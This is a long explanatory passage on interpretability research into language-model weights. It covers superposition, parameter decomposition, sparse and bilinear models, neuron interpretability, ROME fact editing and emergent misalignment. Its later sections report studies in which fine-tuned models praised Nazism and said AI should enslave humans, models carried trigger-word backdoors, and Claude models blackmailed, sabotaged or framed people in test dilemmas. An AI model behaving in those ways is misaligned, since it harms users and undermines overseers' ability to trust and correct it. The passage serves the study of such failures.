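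A conclusion based on a list of a model's parts can be wrong if the list is incomplete or inaccurate. A missing part might be the one that produces the behaviour, and a description based on the inputs somebody tried might be wrong for others. Some behaviours may also come from several parts working together. For example, one part might find whatever follows the word "password" in a prompt, and another might copy text that the model has found. Neither sounds dangerous, but together they can give away a password, so anyone reading the list also has to work out how the parts combine.

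### Three concepts in two dimensions

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity, so neurons are probably not ideal parts to list, although they are the obvious ones. Elhage and colleagues explained polysemanticity by superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping their representations.

Suppose a layer has only two activations in which to record whether a text mentions wine, chess or Peru. It can give each concept a direction, with 120 degrees between them:

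$$\text{wine} = (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{chess} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad \text{Peru} = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions for the concepts present. To read a concept back, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers, adds the results and applies ReLU.

| Concepts in the text | Activations | Wine reading | Chess reading | Peru reading |
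|---|---|---|---|---|
| wine | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chess | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wine and chess | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system works perfectly for one concept at a time, but two concepts weaken each other and three cancel out. If each concept independently appears in one text in 100, only about three texts in 10,000 mention more than one, so errors are rare. That share rises to half of all texts if each concept appears in half of them. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small networks to store five concepts in two activations. The networks stored only the two most important concepts when the concepts were common, but stored more, with some interference, when they were rare.

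Superposition makes weights hard to read because each weight affects several concepts. In the example, any weight attached to the first activation affects the readings for wine, chess and Peru. Superposition also creates meaningless connections. Writing "wine" into the activations lowers the readings for chess and Peru, even though this link serves no purpose in the network. The strong but spurious connections to "Penh" and "Permanente" described earlier may have arisen this way.

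A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* explains. Concepts can be at right angles without lining up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of two bits stored in rotated coordinates. Rotating back separates those bits, but no rotation can separate three concepts superposed in two dimensions.

The usual approach has been to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list. The items show what the model represents, but they explain little about how the weights compute with those representations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) that these second networks have a different mathematical form from the original, which makes it hard to predict how the original will act on texts unlike those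 studied.

### Writing the weights as a sum

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treated all $N$ weights as one list and looked for components, each also a list of $N$ numbers, that add up to it. They defined the network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest description of its behaviour per input, over the training data. The description for an input is short if the network needs only a few components to process it.

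A layer with four weights shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the second component outputs (0, 0), so the layer would still output (4, 4) without all or part of that component. On the input (1, −1), the first component outputs (0, 0) and the second supplies the whole output, (2, −2). Each of the four weights belongs partly to both components, so sorting the weights into groups could not reveal the components.

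Components as large as the whole network take up too much memory. In 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced a version that needs less memory, stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece is a table made by multiplying a column of numbers $u$ by a row of numbers $v$, like both tables on the right above. *Weights Read and Write Features* describes such a piece as reading the incoming activations, by using $v$ to combine them into one number, and writing to the output, by adding that number times $u$.

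The method that Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a language model in 2026 is a stricter version of this, called adversarial parameter decomposition. It works as follows:

1. Write each table of weights as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, $W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$. There can be more pieces than the table has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. Train a separate network to estimate how important each piece is at each token, as a number $g$ from 0 to 1. A piece with $g = 0$ should be removable without any effect on the output.
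3. Multiply each piece by a strength between $g$ and 1. Pieces with $g = 1$ keep their full strength, while those with $g = 0$ can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and compare its output with the original output. Choose the strengths at random in some runs, and in others search for the strengths that do the most damage.
5. Adjust the pieces and the importance estimates to reduce five penalties, and repeat.

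| What the penalty measures | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| change in output at random strengths | faithfulness to the network's computation |
| change in output at the most damaging strengths found | faithfulness to the network's computation |
| total importance of the pieces at each token | few pieces per token |
| how often each piece is important | simple pieces with one job each |
| size of the remainder | pieces that add up to the weights |

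The researchers added the fourth penalty partly because some pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when the number they read was positive and another when it was negative.

The test in steps 3 and 4 is strict because it requires that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Suppose one piece raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. A test that removed all the supposedly unimportant pieces together would leave both out of the explanation, even though the network uses both. The stricter test counts both as important.

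### How much the pieces explain

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million weights and decomposed 24 of its tables, which hold about 28 million weights. They left out the table that converts tokens to activations and back, which holds the rest. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the method used 9,972 in total and an average of 205 at any one token.

Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. In one attention layer, for example, one piece responded to the word "it" and another to newlines and the ends of texts. Two others together made the model attend to recent tokens. These two had substantial weights in several attention heads, the units that run in parallel within an attention layer, although researchers usually credit this behaviour to a single head. Removing one of the two greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other pieces of the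 same type had little effect.

The number of pieces also seems to depend more on the network than on the researchers' settings. When they allowed between half and four times as many pieces, the number that appeared at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, transcoders, a common alternative that imitates a layer's neurons with a longer list of simpler units, used nearly every unit they were given. The stable count partly answers the worry that many explanations fit the same network, but two lists of the same length could still contain different pieces.

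The results are less impressive when the pieces replace the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this by finding the point in training at which the original model predicted text as well as the pieces did.

| Pieces left on (without the remainder) | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
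| only pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Models improve slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large share of the training. The pieces marked as important at each token predict text only about as well as the original model did after 12 per cent of its training. That is still good by the field's standards. The equivalent figure was 10 per cent when a sparse autoencoder with 16 million items replaced a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

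The decomposition did worse under a search for damaging strengths. KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they match, rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching to 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Pieces marked as unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in the wrong combination, and a reader who ignored them would have an incomplete account of the network. The result does not show that the model would misbehave when deployed, because a deployed model runs with all its weights at full strength. Bushnaq and colleagues also think complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

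### Training with most weights at zero

Another approach is to train a network whose weights are easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

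They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything else in the model was held at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Deleting a task's circuit and keeping the rest of the model severely reduced performance on that task.

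The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer produces two signals. One is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. This is good evidence for the explanation because nobody had been looking for that error. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

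These circuits explain small parts of the models. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, 32 of which play no part in the task. The bracket circuit uses four connections in its simplest form, but its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day of work. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests explanations one weight at a time. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models passed, but could not show the same for dense models.

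Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the best models, and found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. So they tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. So far, the bridges link a few signals in the two models and do not explain the dense model's weights.

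### Replacing ReLU with multiplication

In an ordinary network, the effect of a weight depends on which neurons are on, which changes with the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* by changing the MLPs, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers in a transformer. Each neuron in a bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, with no ReLU or similar function. Such models perform competitively with standard ones.

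Any output of a bilinear MLP is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, so a single table $Q$, calculated from the weights, describes it completely. A standard operation called eigendecomposition splits this table into directions $e_i$ and strengths $\lambda_i$:

$$\text{output} = x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2$$

For example, a neuron that multiplies two inputs has

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(x_1-x_2)^2$$

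On the input (3, 1), this gives 4 − 1 = 3. We can see from the formula, without running the network, that the neuron responds positively when the two inputs are alike and negatively when they are opposite. Larger layers have as many directions as inputs, but Pearce and colleagues found that a few directions often accounted for most of the computation and were interpretable, in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models.

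The full set of directions reproduces the MLP's computation exactly, apart from rounding. Dropping the weaker directions shortens the list but leaves out part of the computation. The method is hard to extend beyond one layer because, according to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, the number of directions grows as the network's width raised to the power of the number of layers. For a model with four layers and a width of 768, like Bushnaq and colleagues', that would be about 350 billion directions. The method also doesn't cover attention and works only for bilinear MLPs, although the same paper reports that further training can convert existing language models to use them without an unexpected loss of performance.

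### The case for single neurons

By 2026 some researchers thought the field had given up on neurons too early. If neurons are the right parts, the list of parts already exists, and a reader needs only a description of each. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons needed no more parts than those built from sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

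In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the much broader claim that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for all cars, instead of mixing unrelated concepts to save space.

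For language models, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A neuron's job can be broad. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

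The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure is still far higher than in 2023, when an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standards have all changed, so it is hard to say how much of the increase is due to each. The unexplained 2 to 4 per cent of Qwen3-32B's approximately 3.3 million poles still amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

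*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. An active neuron adds a multiple of the same fixed list of numbers to the activations, whatever made it active. One neuron in an 8-billion-weight Llama model is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

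### Does superposition survive?

These findings are compatible with superposition in some networks. Elhage and colleagues' small networks used it and could even do simple calculations in it, such as finding absolute values. The dispute is about whether large language models use it, and where. Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running list of activations called the residual stream. Linsefors expects concepts to overlap there, because it has to carry so much, but not in the MLP neurons, because interference at every stage would produce too much noise.

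Linsefors also cites the decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which used fewer MLP pieces than the model has MLP neurons. The model has 12,288 of these neurons, and the decomposition used 9,972 pieces in total, including those for attention. If the neurons computed many more things than there are neurons, one would expect more pieces. This argument is reasonable, but the pieces reproduced only part of the model's performance, and a decomposition that missed many rare mechanisms would also give a low count.

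A single direction in a model's activations can have several effects. This is a difficulty for both sides, since superposition and the fixed outputs of neurons both suggest that one direction means one thing. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports a direction that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added. Two other directions each produced one task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt found these directions by optimisation, so the model's own neurons may not behave this way. Still, the results show that a label for what a neuron writes at ordinary strengths might not hold at unusual ones.

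### Weak activations and rare inputs

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, gives more exact figures for the claim. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. The researchers call this effect modest, but in the 67-million-weight model, a 2.9 per cent rise would give a loss equivalent to somewhere between 27 and 82 per cent of training.

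Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied, then tested whether another model could use it. Using only the description, that model could tell passages where the neuron was active from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also imitate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. Neither figure covers weak activations, and descriptions of neurons do not explain attention.

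In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share rose from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent once the count included the neurons that process every token. A full account of a single prediction by a large model could therefore run to hundreds of thousands of entries. These results don't refute Cammarata's estimate, which concerns how readable each neuron is. The group plans to test the 90 per cent figure separately.

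inneratom-ai found, too, that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity in two other mixture-of-experts models came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks a more basic question about which texts the Goodfire results rest on, and wants to see the same tests on nonsense, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and on prompts written to make a model misbehave.

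Rare inputs matter most when the claim is that no part of a network does some particular thing. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and describe one for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. They compared their neurons' activations with those found in a collection of 10 billion tokens. If a neuron had a harmful role that came up once in 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, a search of a collection that size would miss it about nine times out of ten, but someone who knew the right prompt could trigger it at will.

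## Experiments that change chosen weights to find where a behaviour lies

A description of a neuron is a guess about what it does, which researchers can test by changing weights and watching the outputs. They can also start from a behaviour and look for weights that control it, without a complete list of the model's parts. Suppose a model starts to flatter users after further training. If copying some of the changed weights into the original model makes it flatter users too, those changes are sufficient for the flattery. If returning the same weights to their old values in the new model stops the flattery, the changes are necessary for it. A weight-level correlate of a behaviour has to pass both tests, because it is an "if and only if" condition.

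The two tests can disagree. In the small unit with 27 settings, suppose training changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ from 0 to 1, and the behaviour is outputting 1 on at least one input.

| Bias | Changing only $w_1$ | Changing both, then restoring $w_1$ | The change in $w_1$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the behaviour appears | the behaviour remains | sufficient but not necessary |
| −1 | nothing happens | the behaviour disappears | necessary but not sufficient |

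The same change gives opposite results depending on a bias that training did not change. Each result holds for one value of the bias, whereas the correlate (the bias plus any positive weights is above zero) holds for every setting. Experiments on language models have the same limitation, since they test only a few of an enormous number of possible settings.

### Rewriting a single fact

Facts were an early target because a fact is easy to test with one prompt and one answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. They began with causal tracing, which changes only activations:

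1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activations at one layer and one token, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLP blocks in the middle layers seemed to matter most at that token.

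Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks work as a memory. A pattern of activations that stands for the subject, the key $k$, goes in, and a pattern that stands for facts about the subject, the value $v$, comes out. A table of weights does the conversion, $v = Wk$. To replace a fact, they calculate a new table that turns the key $k_*$ into a new value $v_*$ and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

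$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator is the difference between the desired output and the table's current output. $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. The change is a column multiplied by a row, like the rank-one pieces in parameter decomposition, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

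Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that $W$ and $C$ both leave their input unchanged. To make the key (1, 0) produce (0, 2), the gap is (−1, 2) and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (0, 1) still produces (0, 1), so the edit does not affect that subject. But a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8), which partly overlaps with the edited subject's key, used to produce (0.6, 0.8) and now produces (0, 2).

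Spillover of this kind was modest when Meng and colleagues inserted 2,000 false facts, one at a time, into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They counted how often the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, and how often the true answer remained more likely for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| GPT-J | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the question is reworded | Keeps the true answer for similar subjects |
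|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| ordinary training on the new fact, in one layer | 100% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The edits had other side effects. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. An edit also works in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when it is prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark.

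### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Edits worked best in the middle layers, which causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this inference one fact at a time. Causal tracing locates many of GPT-J's facts outside the middle layers. If an edit works because it changes the layer where a fact is stored, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing locates in layer 6.

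Stronger tracing results did not go with more successful edits. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

ROME's high success rate exaggerates the contrast. It scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and adding the tracing results never raised the share explained by more than 3.2 percentage points.

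They attribute this to information building up over many layers, so that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit therefore shows that some change in a layer is sufficient for a new answer, but not that the old weights in that layer were necessary for the old answer.

Later studies found that the locations can be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by filling in blanks instead of working from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, although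 three ways of locating facts agreed closely with one another. Methods that locate a fact and then edit it nevertheless remain among the mainstream approaches, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026).

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Some small changes to a model affect far more of its answers than changing a fact about the Space Needle does. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe one such effect, which they first reported in 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the replies contained code with security flaws and did not mention the flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to praise Nazi ideology, recommend crimes and assert that AI should enslave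 humans.

On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o's rate fell to 6 per cent on a wider set of 48. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The fine-tuning therefore changed something broader than skill at writing bad code.

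Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with open models. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and Soligo's team used examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights became misaligned at rates of up to 40 per cent. The effect appeared even when training could make only a single rank-one change. Such a change can alter all 25 million weights in a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, but 10,000 numbers are enough to describe it.

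This is some of the best evidence that a broad behaviour can have a compact cause in the weights. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* found that changing one layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was enough to produce the misconduct. A fixed pattern derived from that change only partly reproduced the misconduct when added to the original model's activations.

However, these changes were compact because the researchers allowed no others. A rank limit guarantees that whatever change training finds will have a short description, and it may also affect which change training finds. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks, while models kept getting better at the coding task as the rank rose. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026)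 trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time when training was limited to changes of rank 32, and 0.3 per cent of the time when training could alter all the weights freely.

A model can thus learn the narrow task without the broad misconduct. Soligo and colleagues found the same in a later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*. With an extra penalty during training, models gave bad advice in one domain and behaved normally elsewhere. Without the penalty, training tended to produce general misalignment, which fitted the examples better and was less affected by small disturbances.

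### Directions and attention heads in common

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that different routes to emergent misalignment produce similar internal changes. If every route produced the same change, an auditor could look for it in any model of the family. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers subtracted the average activations during aligned answers from those during misaligned answers to get a direction. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and most of their scores were above 0.8.

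*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. The format of the examples also mattered. In a Qwen model, the directions from the medical examples and from the same examples rewritten as code had a similarity of only 0.46.

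They then tested whether a direction from one model could control another. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.30 per cent. Removing the direction found in the insecure-code version of Olmo raised the rate to 15.28 per cent, although removing that direction had worked on the insecure-code version itself.

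Models fine-tuned on similar data do seem to share more than a direction. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on the medical, financial and sports advice. They copied 368 attention heads from each version into the original model, one at a time, and ranked them by how far each pushed the model's activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions, compared with an average of less than 0.001 expected from random rankings.

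They next replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With five chosen heads replaced | With five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, but between 11 and 23 per cent of answers were still misaligned, so not all of the misconduct depends on the changes in these heads. In the reverse test, moving all five heads into the original model shifted its activations only about a fifth to a half of the way towards those of the fine-tuned version. The rates come from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. All three versions began as the same model, so the heads they share are no evidence about models that started from different random weights.

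### A cause and a condition

A small weight change can cause misconduct without being necessary or sufficient for it. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the example of a short circuit that sets fire to a house. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby. It was not necessary for a house fire either, since a dropped cigarette can start one. But it was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that together were sufficient. The same is true of the rank-one change, which depends on billions of other weights that the experiment left alone, and other changes have the same effect.

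Nadaf looked among those other weights for something that makes the misconduct so easy to cause. Nadaf started with Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning and compared its activations on identical replies after telling it that the speaker was either reckless or cautious. The differences lay mostly in a few directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated domains. Nadaf then tested the subspace formed by these directions for necessity and sufficiency.

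| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| the same, with the subspace removed from the activations throughout training | 0.0% |
| the same, with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| no fine-tuning, with the subspace added to the activations | up to 45.4% |

The subspace thus seems necessary for the misconduct to form and sufficient to produce it. Yet once a model had become misaligned, removing the subspace from its activations eliminated only about 36 per cent of the misconduct. Either the misconduct no longer depended only on the subspace by then, or this way of removing the subspace was less effective. The model with the perfect score also failed to learn the narrow bad advice, so it may have lost the capacity to act out any bad character.

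The results for weights were different. Preventing training from updating the weights along the same subspace barely changed the share of misaligned answers, which was 26.6 per cent with the restriction and 26.7 per cent without it. Three attempts to edit the trait out of the weights after training also failed. In one, the component that Nadaf subtracted made up only 0.3 per cent of the total weight change. In another, the edited model could be made misaligned again as easily as before, and about 97 per cent of the direction responsible lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

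A condition on the activations therefore did not translate into an equally simple condition on the weights. However, Nadaf's three edits all made that translation in the same way. Fine-tuning concentrates its changes in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf did not try editing after training. Restricting those directions during training reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but also weakened its ability to portray a bad character on request.

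Steering a model away from a direction during training can increase the behaviour that the steering was meant to reduce. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from about 19 to about 28 per cent. In a 7-billion-weight model, they rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent. Steering in random directions did not have this effect.

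### Spares and counterweights

Necessity tests can also mislead when other parts of a network compensate for the removed part. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the Chinchilla 7B experiments described earlier, in which removing a layer had a much smaller effect than the layer's apparent contribution. Chinchilla compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks with redundant parts.

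The same measurements can arise without a backup component. Suppose one layer adds 10 to the score of "Seattle" and a later layer always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the first one added, leaving a net contribution of 3. Removing the first layer also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. Another component seems to have made up 70 per cent of the loss, although nothing has replaced the first layer.

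*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair is of this kind. In a task like the earlier one with Juana, Kristi and the mango, seven attention heads that had seemed to compensate for removed heads turned out to be counterweights, which already opposed those heads in the intact model. A spare head would add an alternative to the condition in a correlate, whereas a counterweight adds only a negative term to a sum. *The Hydra Effect* also reported late layers that push down the model's leading answer, so both mechanisms may operate in the same network.

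### Misconduct that returns

An edit or a round of training can also suppress a behaviour without removing what makes it easy to produce. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers corrected for superficial features of the training data, the models repeatedly became misaligned and realigned as the examples changed. Measurements of the weight changes sometimes shifted with the behaviour, but not consistently enough to predict when it would change.

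One would expect such cycles if a small change in the weights were enough to switch a model from one behaviour to the other. A condition that is true of today's version may then be false after a little more training. The misconduct may also stay hidden in a version that appears safe. Betley and colleagues trained models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, so testing them without that word would not have revealed the misconduct.

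### Training that carries over

Another way to find out whether a trait has one basis in the weights or several is to train it away in one situation and check whether it persists in others. If a single set of weights were responsible, training that removed the trait in one situation should remove it in all of them.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of further training, mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and models related to Claude Haiku 4.5. They tested the models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

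| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 22% |
| dilemmas like those in the tests, with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| similar dilemmas, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| more of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

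The advice conversations were the least like the tests, because the user had to act and the model only talked. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training.

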